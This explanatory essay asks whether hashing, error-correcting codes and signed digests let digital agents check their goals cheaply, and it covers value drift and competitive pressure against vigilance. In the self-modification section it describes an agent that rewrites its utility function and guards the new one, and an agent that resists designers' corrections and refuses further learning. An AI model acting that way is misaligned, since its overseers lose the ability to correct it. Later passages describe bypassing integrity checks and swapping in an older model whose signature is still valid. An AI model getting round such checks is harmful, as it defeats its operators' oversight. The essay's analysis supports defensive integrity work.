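# Whether hashing and error correction let digital agents check their goals at almost no cost

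## The claim and the assumptions it needs

A goal-integrity check is any procedure that tests whether an AI agent's goals are still the intended ones. An agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The agent or somebody responsible for it may run the check, which can involve anything from comparing two files to weeks of testing. Checks matter most for agents that run for a long time, copy themselves or keep learning, since their goals have many chances to change in ways that neither the original agent nor its makers intended. Such a change is called value drift, and the resources an agent continues to devote to checks are called its vigilance.

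Digital agents seem to have a great advantage over people and institutions in keeping their goals unchanged. A computer can copy a file exactly and then confirm the copy by comparing digests, which are short, fixed-length fingerprints that in practice differ if even one bit of the files differs. Error-correcting codes add extra bits to the data so that the computer can find and repair a limited number of wrong bits. Some people conclude that a digital agent can guard its goals using almost no resources, and that competition would therefore hardly favour agents that stop guarding theirs. This conclusion depends on several assumptions, some of which are much safer than others.

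### Why an agent would keep its goal

The standard argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes tendencies he expected in advanced AI systems of any design unless explicitly counteracted. One is to protect the utility function, the rule that assigns each possible outcome a number for its desirability. If that rule changes, the agent will start producing outcomes that its current rule may score badly. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, gives the example of a book-loving agent that a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, turns into a burner of books. The changed agent actively works against its old goal, which is worse than neglecting it.

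Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's tendency to protect its final goals from change. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent their alteration. Bostrom limited the argument to final goals, the things an agent pursues for their own sake. Subgoals should change whenever the agent learns something relevant. For example, a delivery robot that learns a bridge is closed should drop the subgoal of crossing it. This limit is hard to apply to a system in which nobody can tell the final goals from the subgoals.

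An agent that copies itself has another reason to check goals. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro observed that a system can protect itself against destruction by making copies of itself and spreading them out, but will be more certain of its own commitment to its utility function than of its copies' commitment. A reliable way to check a copy would remove much of that doubt.

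Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed exceptions. For instance, an agent might rewrite its goals to make a promise or a threat credible. Another exception concerns the resources needed to keep a goal. According to Bostrom, an agent has a reason to discard part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of resources to store or process and will hardly ever make a difference. Omohundro thought this case was unlikely to come up.

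The same reasoning applies to checks, though. Suppose a check uses resources worth c, the goal has changed since the last check with probability p, and acting on the changed goal would cause a loss of L, measured by the agent's original goal. A check that reliably catches and reverses the change is worth running when c is less than p × L. Even if p is only one in a million, when L is everything the agent would ever achieve, the check is worth running if c is less than a millionth of that total.

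In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument's basic premise that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. They argue that once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, and so does not fail to take the means to any goal it has. If they are right, designers cannot expect agents to preserve their goals by default and have to build goal preservation in. The people responsible for an agent would then have more reason to check its goals, and the resources needed for each check would matter just as much.

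### Agents that would rewrite their goals

Even if the argument is sound, it holds only for agents that evaluate their future in a particular way. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked this out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, using a formal model in which an agent can rewrite its goals without effort. At each time step t, the agent chooses both an action and the utility function uₜ₊₁ it will have at the next step. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less.

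What they call a hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have by then. It maximises the expected value of

uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + γ²uₜ₊₃ + …

where each u scores the history up to that point, and the agent itself gets to choose every u in the sum. Its best choice is a function that returns 1 whatever happens. The sum is then 1/(1 − γ), the most that any agent could get; with γ = 0.99 it comes to 100. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug: a typed command can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. After typing it, the agent has a perfect score and no further use for chess. It only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back. Such an agent could be extremely vigilant on behalf of the wrong goal.

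Everitt and colleagues call an agent realistic if it scores the whole future by its current utility function and takes into account that a changed successor would choose different actions. If such an agent found the same bug, it would foresee that its successor would play bad chess, and it would leave the function alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy a realistic agent switches to is still optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations that its own choices lead to. They also describe an ignorant agent, which judges by its current function but overlooks how self-modification changes its later actions, so it is indifferent to rewriting itself and may do so by accident. Omohundro's drive therefore requires an agent to foresee the effects of self-modification as well as judge them by its present goals. Systems that maximise the utility of each moment as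 it comes, as in reinforcement learning (training by reward), have an incentive to rewrite themselves.

The proof by Everitt and colleagues covers only changes that an agent makes knowingly. It assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it, and it leaves out changes made by anyone else. A failing memory chip, an intruder or further training can alter a goal without the agent choosing it, and these are the cases in which a check would be useful. The realistic agent also has drawbacks. It resists its designers when they try to correct a badly specified goal. If they want it to learn its values by updating its utility function, it will prefer to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

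### Goals in a file and values in a network

In that model the utility function is a separate object that the agent can swap for another. Some real programs are built this way. A chess program, for example, might have a small file that assigns 1 to a win, 0.5 to a draw and 0 to a loss. The rest of the program searches possible moves and picks the one with the highest expected score. Anyone can open the file and see the program's goal. If someone swapped the 1 and the 0, the same search code would favor moves likely to lose. An explicit goal is one written in a separate, readable part of a system, and here it takes up a few dozen bytes.

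A language model has no separate file that stores its goals. It is a neural network that turns text into numbers, does many rounds of arithmetic on them, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs are called its weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs come closer to what the trainers want. Suppose the trained model usually refuses to help plan a burglary and admits ignorance rather than inventing an answer. Neither habit is written in a line of text inside the model. Both are spread across the weights, along with what the model has learned about grammar and geography. Such dispositions to prefer and choose in certain ways are called learned values. Someone can confirm that today's weights match yesterday's bit for bit and still have little idea which values those weights produce.

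Omohundro expected agents to move from the language model's arrangement towards the chess program's. He said designers might begin by burying a goal somewhere in an algorithm, but a system that foresees future modifications to itself should make its present goals very clear. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of whether advanced AI could fix values in place for millions of years, leaves open whether this will happen. It points out that humans, the one known example of general intelligence, seem to store their values as a combination of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, so the case of learned values matters more for now.

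To estimate the resources that checks need, this section assumes a specific agent, a language model with one trillion one-byte weights. It acts by writing text and running code. The weights take up one terabyte (1 TB, or eight trillion bits) and are spread across the memory of 16 accelerators, the chips that do a neural network's arithmetic, with 62.5 gigabytes on each. The chess program's scoring file is more than ten billion times smaller. The agent's operators can copy it, train it further, and save a snapshot that they can later compare it with or restore.

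### What competition might do to vigilance

Checks use computing time, memory, and the attention of whoever reads the results. If many digital agents competed for hardware and paid for new copies of themselves out of their earnings, one line of copies could skip the checks and put the savings into growth. It would gain a little on the others in every round, and the gains would compound until most existing agents descended from ones that skipped the checks. Their goals might not have changed yet, but drift would now go unnoticed. Some altered goals would favour growth more than the original did, and agents with those goals would spread in turn. *AGI and Lock-in* sets out to dispute, among other views of the long-term future, the extreme version of this process, in which Darwinian pressure rapidly pushes intelligent life towards maximal reproductive fitness.

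An agent may have an excellent reason to spend resources c on a check when p × L is large, but that does not protect it from competition. L measures a loss by the agent's own goal, and its rivals' growth does not depend on that goal. A variant that has stopped caring about L saves c by skipping the check. Some checks also catch faults that would slow the agent down, and skipping those would hurt any agent. The concern is with checks that protect only the goal.

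### The reply and its premises

The usual reply is that digital copying leaves selection very little to work on. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, gave an early version. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was answering the view that limited resources and competing replicators are enough to produce selection pressure, and he asked how much pressure they produce. For this he used Price's equation, from evolutionary biology:

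change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. If the characteristic hardly varies between individuals, its average hardly changes, however fierce the competition. Yudkowsky applied this to self-copying machines of molecular size. If every machine carries the same encrypted instructions, and the cipher garbles the whole text when a single bit flips, a copying error can't produce a slightly different set of working instructions. Assembly errors don't pass to later generations either, because each offspring gets a digital copy of the original text.

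Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, make the same point in biologists' terms. They say that replicators that never vary are only "units of selection", and that a population of them cannot evolve by natural selection. But they caution that a robot arm might pass a construction error on to the arms it builds, even though the blueprint is unchanged. Yudkowsky had considered such errors and expected them to matter little. He imagined one that lets a machine copy itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000, an advantage of one part in a hundred million.

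His argument needs some care when applied to vigilance, because the conditions he listed, including faithful heredity and frequent births over many generations, are conditions for building complex adaptations. Losing a check is much simpler. Deleting one line of code may be enough, or an operator may switch the check off to save money. Exact copying then passes on the omission as faithfully as it would have passed on the check. The rarity of copying errors is therefore not enough to support the reply, which also depends on the claim that checks use so few resources that a variant without them gains almost nothing.

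*AGI and Lock-in* leans on the first half of this reasoning, holding that digital error correction could keep the content of a goal intact for billions of years, while Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry reject the reply, on the ground that an AI which maintains its own hardware would evolve in spite of such correction. Written out in full, the reply has five premises:

1. Checking that an agent's stored bits are unchanged is cheap.
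2. The bits that pass the check are the bits that actually run.
3. If the bits are unchanged, the goals are unchanged.
4. The agent can stay unchanged and still compete.
5. Selection against a trait weakens as the trait's cost falls.

Premise 1 is an engineering claim. Anyone with the hardware can test it by measuring the resources needed to read a terabyte of data, compute its digest and compare that with a trusted digest.

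The earlier example of the faulty robot arm applies to premise 2. The file on disk may be intact while one of the 16 accelerators holds a damaged copy of its part of the file, or while the machine runs a different file.

Premise 3 can fail even for the chess program, because the scoring file can stay the same while a change elsewhere in the program alters which positions count as a win. Checking the whole program closes this gap. *AGI and Lock-in* raises a general form of the problem: most goals refer to concepts that the system has learned, and if those concepts shift, it is unclear what happens to the goals. The language model's goals and concepts are all in its weights, but what it does also depends on the text it is given, which is different every time.

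Premise 4 has the least support in the literature on stable goals. Error correction guarantees that a computer stores data and executes programs correctly. As *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges, it does not prevent changes that arise when a system processes data correctly, and an AI working in the real world has to keep learning facts and revising its heuristics. The paper suggests remedies, such as often resetting agents to a tested state and having other AI systems supervise those that cannot be reset. It concludes that an institution could, more likely than not, practically eliminate internal drift this way. But this conclusion assumes that the institution already dominates the world and can stop anyone from running a rival AI, so its own agents do not need to be competitive. Extending the conclusion to a world of competing agents requires another assumption to replace that dominance.

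Premise 5 follows almost directly from Price's equation if "cost" means everything an agent gives up by being vigilant. That includes the electricity used to compute a digest. If an agent can pass the check only by staying unchanged while its rivals keep learning, selection also acts on the learning it misses, which may be by far the larger part of the cost.

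## Storing and copying a goal without errors

Stored bits sometimes change by accident. A disk drive records each bit by magnetising a small patch of material in one of two directions, and the patch may later flip, or noise may cause the reading circuit to report the wrong value. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) treats this as the same problem as sending data over a noisy telephone line. Engineers can build better but increasingly expensive hardware, or they can accept the errors and correct them using the extra bits of an error-correcting code. Such codes add very little overhead for stored data. Protecting a computation adds much more, and neither kind of protection works if all the copies go wrong together.

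### From a parity bit to a repair

The simplest way to detect an error is to add a parity bit. The computer counts the 1s in a group of bits and sets the parity bit so that the total number of 1s is even. If one bit later flips, the total becomes odd and the computer detects the error. It can't identify which bit flipped, and if two bits flip, the total is even again and the error goes unnoticed.

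A computer can repair data using parity alone if it already knows where the damage is. Gresham College's *Error Control Coding* (2022) gives the example of three disk drives that hold two drives' worth of data. Each bit on the third drive is the parity of the two bits in the same position on the others, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If the first drive holds 0010 and the second 1010, the third holds 1000. When the second drive fails, the computer applies the same rule to the first and third drives and recovers 1010.

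To repair a flip in an unknown position, the computer needs several parity checks that overlap. The (7,4) Hamming code adds three parity bits to every four data bits. Bit 5 is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3, bit 6 is the parity of bits 2, 3 and 4, and bit 7 is the parity of bits 1, 3 and 4. The data 1000 therefore becomes 1000101. In an example that MacKay works through, the second bit then flips, so that the computer reads 1100101 and repeats the three checks:

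| Check | Bits covered | Values read | Number of 1s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | fails |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | fails |
| C | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | passes |

Bit 2 is the only bit in both A and B but not in C, so the computer flips it back. Three checks can pass or fail in eight combinations, one for "no error" and one for each of the seven positions. The code can therefore repair any single flip, including a flip in a parity bit.

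This method fails when two bits flip. If bits 3 and 7 flip instead, checks A and B fail again, so the computer changes bit 2, which was correct, leaving three wrong bits.

Three check bits for four data bits is still a lot of overhead, but the overhead shrinks as the groups get larger, because each additional check roughly doubles the number of positions that the pattern of failed checks can identify. Server memory commonly stores 8 check bits with every 64 data bits, an overhead of 12.5%. Seven checks can identify 127 positions, enough for the 64 data bits and the seven check bits themselves, while six could identify only 63. The eighth bit is a parity bit for the whole group. If some of the seven checks fail but the number of 1s in the whole group is still even, two bits must have flipped, and the memory reports an error instead of making a bad repair.

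### How much storage the example agent needs

The language model agent has eight trillion bits of weights. Suppose that a computer checks them at regular intervals and repairs what it can, and that each bit has a probability p = one in a million of going wrong in each interval. With a single copy and no extra bits, about 8 million bits will be wrong by the end of the first interval.

With three copies, the computer can take a majority vote on each bit. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three copies are wrong in the same position, which has a probability of about 3p². Over eight trillion bits, that comes to about 24 errors. With five copies, at least three have to be wrong. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the probability is about 10p³, and the expected number of errors is 0.00008. With daily repairs, three copies will accumulate nearly 9,000 lasting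 errors a year, and five copies about one every 34 years.

Five copies take up four extra terabytes, but codes can do as well with far less extra storage. MacKay mentions BCH codes, which generalise the Hamming code to repair several flips in one block. In blocks of up to 32,767 bits, a BCH code needs at most 15 check bits for each flip it must be able to repair. If the operators divide the weights into blocks of 32,000 bits and add 90 check bits to each, the computer can repair any six flips in a block.

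| Method | Extra storage | Expected errors left after one interval |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | none | 8 million wrong bits |
| Majority of three | 2 TB | 24 wrong bits |
| Majority of five | 4 TB | 0.00008 wrong bits |
| 8 check bits per 64 | 125 GB | 320 groups with two wrong bits, reported but not repaired |
| 90 check bits per 32,000 | 2.8 GB | about 0.00002 wrong bits |

The last method beats five full copies with less than a thousandth of their extra storage. Repetition wastes storage because it gives every bit its own spares, and hardly any bit will need them. A block of 32,000 bits has on average only 0.03 flips in an interval. A code lets the whole block share a small pool of check bits, with just enough to identify the few positions that changed. Identifying one position among 32,767 takes 15 bits, so six positions take 90.

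The memory code does less well on its own, but its errors are mostly harmless because the computer detects the 320 groups it could not repair and can fetch them from a backup. A group with three flipped bits is more dangerous, since the memory may repair it wrongly without any warning, but at this error rate one would occur only about once in 130 intervals.

Codes also stop errors from building up when an agent copies itself. Suppose each copy is made from the previous one, and each copying step flips one bit in a million. After a thousand steps without repair, about one bit in a thousand would be wrong. If the computer repairs the blocks with the BCH code at each step, the expected total is 0.02 wrong bits in the entire set of weights. This supports the part of the reply that relies on copying errors being rare. *AGI and Lock-in* contrasts this with biological diseases, whose evolution depends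 on occasional errors in copying DNA or RNA.

### The limit that Shannon found

In 1948 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved that the error probability can be pushed towards zero without endlessly adding redundancy to every bit of data. Engineers had widely believed that this was impossible. According to his noisy-channel coding theorem, every noisy channel has a capacity, the largest share of its bits that can carry data reliably. For any share below the capacity, there are codes that make the error probability as small as desired. A smaller error probability requires longer blocks, but the proportion of extra bits can stay the same.

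MacKay gives the example of a disk drive that gets one bit in ten wrong. An engineer storing repeated copies of each bit would need about sixty such drives to build one with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Each drive has a capacity of 0.53, so by Shannon's theorem two are enough. Two are also enough for an error probability of 10⁻²⁴, although the drives might have to be bigger to fit the longer blocks.

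At the example agent's error rate of one in a million, the theoretical minimum is about 21 extra megabytes for the whole terabyte. The BCH code uses over a hundred times as much but still adds less than 0.3%. Shannon's theorem doesn't provide a method for constructing good codes, but *AGI and Lock-in* points out that the best codes now come close to the limit it sets.

### Errors during computation

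An agent also has to compute with its weights, and the circuits that do the arithmetic, count the votes or run the parity checks can all fail. John von Neumann studied this problem in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*.

His first method was to run three identical machines and take the majority of their outputs. Let ε be the probability that a component malfunctions in any one operation. The component that counts the votes can malfunction too, so the final output can never have an error probability below ε. If each of the three machines is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the vote is wrong with probability

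ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

which is close to ε + 3η² when both numbers are small. As long as ε is below one in six, repeated voting settles at an error level slightly above ε. At higher values of ε the output gradually becomes no better than a coin toss. His full construction needed even better components, with an ε below 0.73%, and it roughly tripled the circuit for every successive step in the calculation. A calculation with 160 steps would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components.

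His second method needed far fewer components. Each signal travels on a bundle of wires instead of a single wire. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the signal counts as a yes, and if at most 7% are on, a no. After every operation, another layer of components pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off, so that errors don't accumulate. For components that fail once in 200 operations, von Neumann calculated that a bundle of 1,000 wires would malfunction 2.7% of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 only 1.6 times in ten billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Making the bundles a quarter larger would make it 1,600 times more reliable. He concluded that the method was impractical with the technology of the time.

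The steep improvement matters more today than the 14,000, which depends on how unreliable he assumed his components were. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe a simple modern version, which breaks a computation into parts, runs each part on several pieces of hardware, and passes on the most common output. Each additional piece of hardware divides the error rate by a roughly constant factor, so redundancy only has to grow in proportion to log w to keep the chance of any error fixed as the number of operations, w, grows. The protected computation therefore takes a number of operations proportional to w log w instead of w. Going from 10¹⁸ operations to 10²⁴, a million times as many, raises log w by only a third.

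Some computations can't avoid this logarithmic factor. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a lower bound for the redundancy of reliable networks*, proved that a circuit of noisy components needs it to compute even the parity of its inputs reliably. They also replaced part of a 1977 proof that they considered incorrect. Other designs do better when measured by space. Gacs (1989), in *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays*, described a grid of unreliable elements that can compute reliably in only a constant multiple of the space that reliable elements would need.

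The overhead of error correction can be large even if it grows slowly. An agent that runs every calculation three times to take a vote needs about three times the hardware of a rival that runs each calculation once, so it would fall behind in a competitive market. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions that ordinary hardware is reliable enough that people rarely bother with error-corrected computation. An agent could use it only for a few critical operations, such as the goal-integrity check. If the check takes up 0.01% of the agent's computing time, running it three times adds only another 0.02%.

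### A billion years of storage

Error correction inside one machine can't recover the data if a fire destroys the machine. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore also proposes keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that are lost. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that events big enough to overwhelm error correction are rare and usually easy to notice, either because somebody sees the cause, such as an earthquake, or because the damaged system stops working. Such events would destroy all the information only if they struck every location before anyone could replace the lost copies.

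In reply to a reader, Finnveden roughly estimated how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) free of errors for a billion years. He used a computer memory error rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, which with daily repairs is tens of thousands of times lower than the one in a million above. He assumed that the computer would reset each bit to the majority of its copies once a day. A single unprotected bit would have only a 0.4% chance of staying unchanged for the billion years. With three copies of each bit, the petabyte would still end up with a million or more errors. With five, it would have a 99.99% chance of having none.

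For larger accidents, he assumed that each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and that someone notices at once and replaces the site within a day. With five sites, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one is working at every moment of the billion years. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 petabytes of storage to protect one petabyte of data.

This is far more storage than necessary, because the calculation uses plain repetition within each site. At the same error rate, a BCH code with 45 check bits for every 32,000 data bits would give the petabyte about a 99.98% chance of surviving a billion years of daily repairs without an error. The total would fall from 25 petabytes to just over five. The example agent would need about five terabytes spread over five sites. An operator running thousands of copies of the agent needs only one such archive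 for all of them.

Finnveden also considered a civilisation that has to compete with others. He thought that storing every bit it ever produced or used 25 times over would be a big handicap, but that protecting only a few crucial files this way, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would be a small one. The same distinction applies to an agent, whose weights need a permanent archive while most of the text and intermediate results it produces do not.

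### What the calculations assume

All of these methods need discrete data. A computer can repair a stored bit because only two values are possible, so a slightly weak signal for a 1 can still be read as a 1. If a circuit stored a weight as a continuous voltage and the voltage drifted from 0.7312 to 0.7315, nothing would show that the new value was wrong. The example agent meets this requirement because each of its one-byte weights can take only 256 values. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that almost all current AI systems use discrete numbers and a digital computer can simulate an analogue one as precisely as necessary.

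The repairs also have to continue, because stored information decays unless something actively maintains it (Gács 1986). Von Neumann worked out how fast this happens in a simple memory element that makes an error with probability ε at each step. If the element starts with the right value, the probability that it still holds that value after s steps is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ. With ε at one in a million, this falls to 57% after a million steps, hardly better than guessing. Delaying repairs also lets errors build up. If the example agent's operators wait ten times as long between repairs, each bit is ten times as likely to go wrong in the meantime, and a majority vote of three leaves about 2,400 errors instead of 24.

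Repair requires working hardware. As Finnveden put it, error correction won't help if an entire magnetic drive loses its magnetism. His estimate therefore assumes a civilisation that keeps supplying electricity and replacing old machines. An agent that is already running needs most of this anyway.

The weakest assumption is that errors in separate copies are independent. The probability 10p³ for a vote of five comes from multiplying the copies' error rates, which is valid only if an error in one copy doesn't make an error in another more likely. Laas, in *Fault Tolerant Computing*, distinguishes between defects in a machine and faults that arise while it is running, for example from radiation. Faults that arise during running usually produce random, independent errors, but defects usually produce predictable errors that occur together.

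Suppose a defective memory chip flips one bit of the goal before the computer makes the five copies. All five copies then contain the same wrong bit, so a majority vote picks the wrong value, and adding more copies doesn't help. Check bits don't help either if the computer calculates them after the flip, since they will match the damaged data.

Even if faults that affect all the copies at once are rare, they can cause most of the errors that remain after the vote. In the example, each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong per interval. If one in a million of those errors affects every copy, about eight of the agent's eight trillion bits will be wrong after the vote. Five copies that failed independently would leave an average of only 0.00008 wrong bits, which is 100,000 times fewer. Increasing the number of copies to nine would still leave about eight wrong bits, because these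 faults affect every copy.

The distant sites could also fail from a common cause. Under Finnveden's assumptions, all five would fail on the same day about once in 2.7 trillion years. Any common cause more frequent than that will determine how long the data lasts. An event that destroys all five sites once every hundred million years, on average, would almost certainly happen within a billion years.

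*AGI and Lock-in* assumes that small hardware errors are independent. It doesn't assume this for larger disturbances, and relies on those being noticeable. That is reasonable for earthquakes but less convincing for a bug in the copying software, which could damage the same block at every site while everything appeared to run normally. Von Neumann assumed independent malfunctions only for simplicity and called dependent ones "a good deal more realistic". He also warned that a machine could preserve its own mistakes and repeat them. Operators can reduce these risks by using different hardware and software at different sites, and by calculating the check bits before the data passes through any machine they don't trust. This takes more engineering work but hardly any more storage.

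An error-correcting code can only restore what was last encoded, so it may not catch a deliberate change. If an intruder replaces the agent's weights and calculates matching check bits, every parity check will pass, and later repairs will preserve the intruder's version. To detect the substitution, the operators have to compare the weights with a trusted record of the original.

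## Verifying a copy by its digest, and what that costs

The most direct way to keep a trusted record of the example agent would be to store a second copy of all its weights where an intruder couldn't reach it. Each comparison would mean reading both copies, two terabytes in total. If the operators store a digest instead, the record is 32 bytes, which they could print on paper, and each check requires reading only the copy being tested.

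The procedure has six steps:

1. While the original is still trustworthy, a computer runs it through a hash function to get its digest.
2. The operators sign the digest, so that others can tell whose it is.
3. They copy the weights to a new machine.
4. The new machine computes the digest of what arrived.
5. It verifies the signature and compares the two digests.
6. If anything fails to match, it refuses to load the weights.

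*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes a check of this kind for KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters of servers. In strict mode, a model doesn't start if its digest is wrong, its signature is missing, or the verifying program crashes. If a missing signature were allowed, an attacker who controlled the storage could get past the check by deleting it. The drawback is that the same attacker can stop the model from starting, which Kliukovkin considers the right trade-off. The proposal also includes a mode that only issues a warning, which Kliukovkin regards as a temporary stage with no security value.

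A digest check fails if even one bit is wrong. At the memory error rate that Finnveden used, about 120 of the agent's eight trillion bits would flip every day in memory without error correction, or about five an hour. An hourly check would therefore almost always fail. Error-correcting codes have to repair ordinary errors first, and the digest then confirms that the repair worked.

### What a hash function guarantees

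Digests come from cryptographic hash functions. SHA-256, the most common choice for model files, produces a 256-bit digest. The same input always gives the same digest, but changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the digest, with no pattern that anyone has learned to exploit. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) lists two properties that such functions should have. It should be hard to find an input that produces a given digest (preimage resistance), and hard to find two different inputs with the same digest (collision resistance).

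The digest of a damaged copy is effectively a random pick from 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so it matches the original's digest with a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or one in 10⁷⁷. If a million copies of the agent each suffered new damage every second for a billion years and were checked each time, there would be about 3 × 10²² checks, and the expected number of damaged copies that passed would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁵. A damaged copy is far more likely to pass because of a fault in the circuit that compares the digests.

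Deliberate changes are different, because an attacker can try many versions and keep one that works. Matching the digest of an existing file takes around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The task is easier for an attacker who can prepare both files, such as a supplier who wants the operators to sign a harmless set of weights and then swaps in a harmful set with the same digest. Any matching pair would do, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files, so about 2¹²⁸ attempts are enough. At 10²⁴ attempts per second, that would still take ten million years.

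These figures assume that brute force is the best attack. Nobody has proved this for SHA-256, and researchers have found faster ways to produce collisions in two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1. An operator who wants to rely on a digest for centuries should expect to replace the hash function eventually. Replacing it takes one more pass over the data, provided the operator does it while the old function is still secure.

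### Splitting the work with a Merkle tree

SHA-256 processes its input in blocks of 64 bytes, and each step mixes the next block with the result of the previous step. Hashing the example agent takes nearly 16 billion steps, which must run one after another, so extra processor cores don't help.

A Merkle tree removes this bottleneck. The computer cuts the file into blocks, which it can hash in parallel. It then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one digest is left, the root. Changing any block changes the root. NVIDIA's *Improve Data Integrity and Security with Accelerated Hash Functions and Merkle Trees* works through an example with eight blocks, A to H. To check block E alone, a computer needs the trusted root and the digests of F, the pair GH, and the group ABCD. It hashes E, combines the result with F's digest, then with GH's, then with ABCD's, and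 compares the outcome with the root.

With blocks of 8,192 bytes, the default in Sentry, the example agent has about 122 million blocks, and its tree has 27 levels above them. Checking a single block therefore takes 27 other digests, less than a kilobyte in total. If the root of a copy is wrong, the operators can follow the mismatch down the tree to the damaged block and fetch only those 8 kilobytes from the archive. If training changes a few layers of the network, the computer has to recompute only the branches that contain them, but if training adjusts every weight, it has to recompute the whole tree.

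Smaller blocks locate damage more precisely but leave more digests to store. A full tree for the example agent takes up nearly 8 gigabytes. Many tools use a simpler, two-level arrangement, in which one final hash covers a list of the pieces' digests. *AFTUNE*, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), uses it to record a model's states during training, where hashing everything in sequence would slow the training down. Schrock (2025), in *add shard benchmark experiment*, measured how piece size affected the list for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model whose files take up 2.2 terabytes. The list took up about 700 megabytes with 1-megabyte pieces and half a megabyte with 2-gigabyte pieces. In *change default shard size to 1GB* (2025), he then made one gigabyte the default piece size for the signing tool he was testing.

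### Who signed the digest

An intruder who can change the weights can also replace a digest stored next to them, just as they could replace the check bits of an error-correcting code. If one organisation runs the agent, it can keep the 32-byte digest somewhere the intruder can't write to. When copies pass between organisations, the usual solution is a digital signature. The owner signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but can't produce a new one.

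*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for this, from a foundation that works on open-source software security. The format lists the digest of every file in a model and puts one signature over the whole list. The files can include the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model. For the chess program, the same format could cover the search code and the scoring file.

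Private keys can leak. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore, describes a system that issues a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model and records each signature in a public log. A rogue employee can still sign a model, but the company can find the signature afterwards if somebody monitors the log.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer deserves trust or that the copy is the right version. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, leaves the user to decide whether to trust the signer. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker can substitute an older model signed by the same owner, and its signature will still be valid. If an agent's makers have since corrected its goals, this substitution could restore the uncorrected version. The check therefore has to confirm the version as well as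 the signer, or compare the copy with one specific digest.

Recent attacks have worried cryptographers more about signatures and ciphers than about hash functions. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a way to recover the private key of HAWK-256, a small test version of a proposed signature scheme, in under four hours on a 96-core server. The model also sped up an attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher by a factor of 200 to 800. Neither result affects systems in use. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (December 2026) reports that the two companies' researchers found the weaknesses that prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency. An agent meant to run for decades should use the newer standards designed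 to withstand quantum computers, which are unaffected. A stored digest that needs no signature avoids the problem.

### Copies that are meant to differ

Checking a digest only works if the copy should be bit-identical to the original, which often isn't the case. To fit a model on smaller machines, people quantize it, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits. The quantized model has a completely different digest, so the signature on the original can't be used to check it.

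Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None included enough information about how the publisher had made the files for an outsider to reproduce them exactly from the original model. One obstacle was a compiler setting for rounding in floating-point arithmetic, which changes some of the stored bits. When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing settings for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor.

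The publisher could sign the quantized file, but this would only prove who made it. To show that the conversion is faithful, somebody has to repeat it and compare digests. The example agent's operators can avoid most of this work by converting the weights once, signing the one-byte version, and making every later copy from that.

### How fast computers can hash a model

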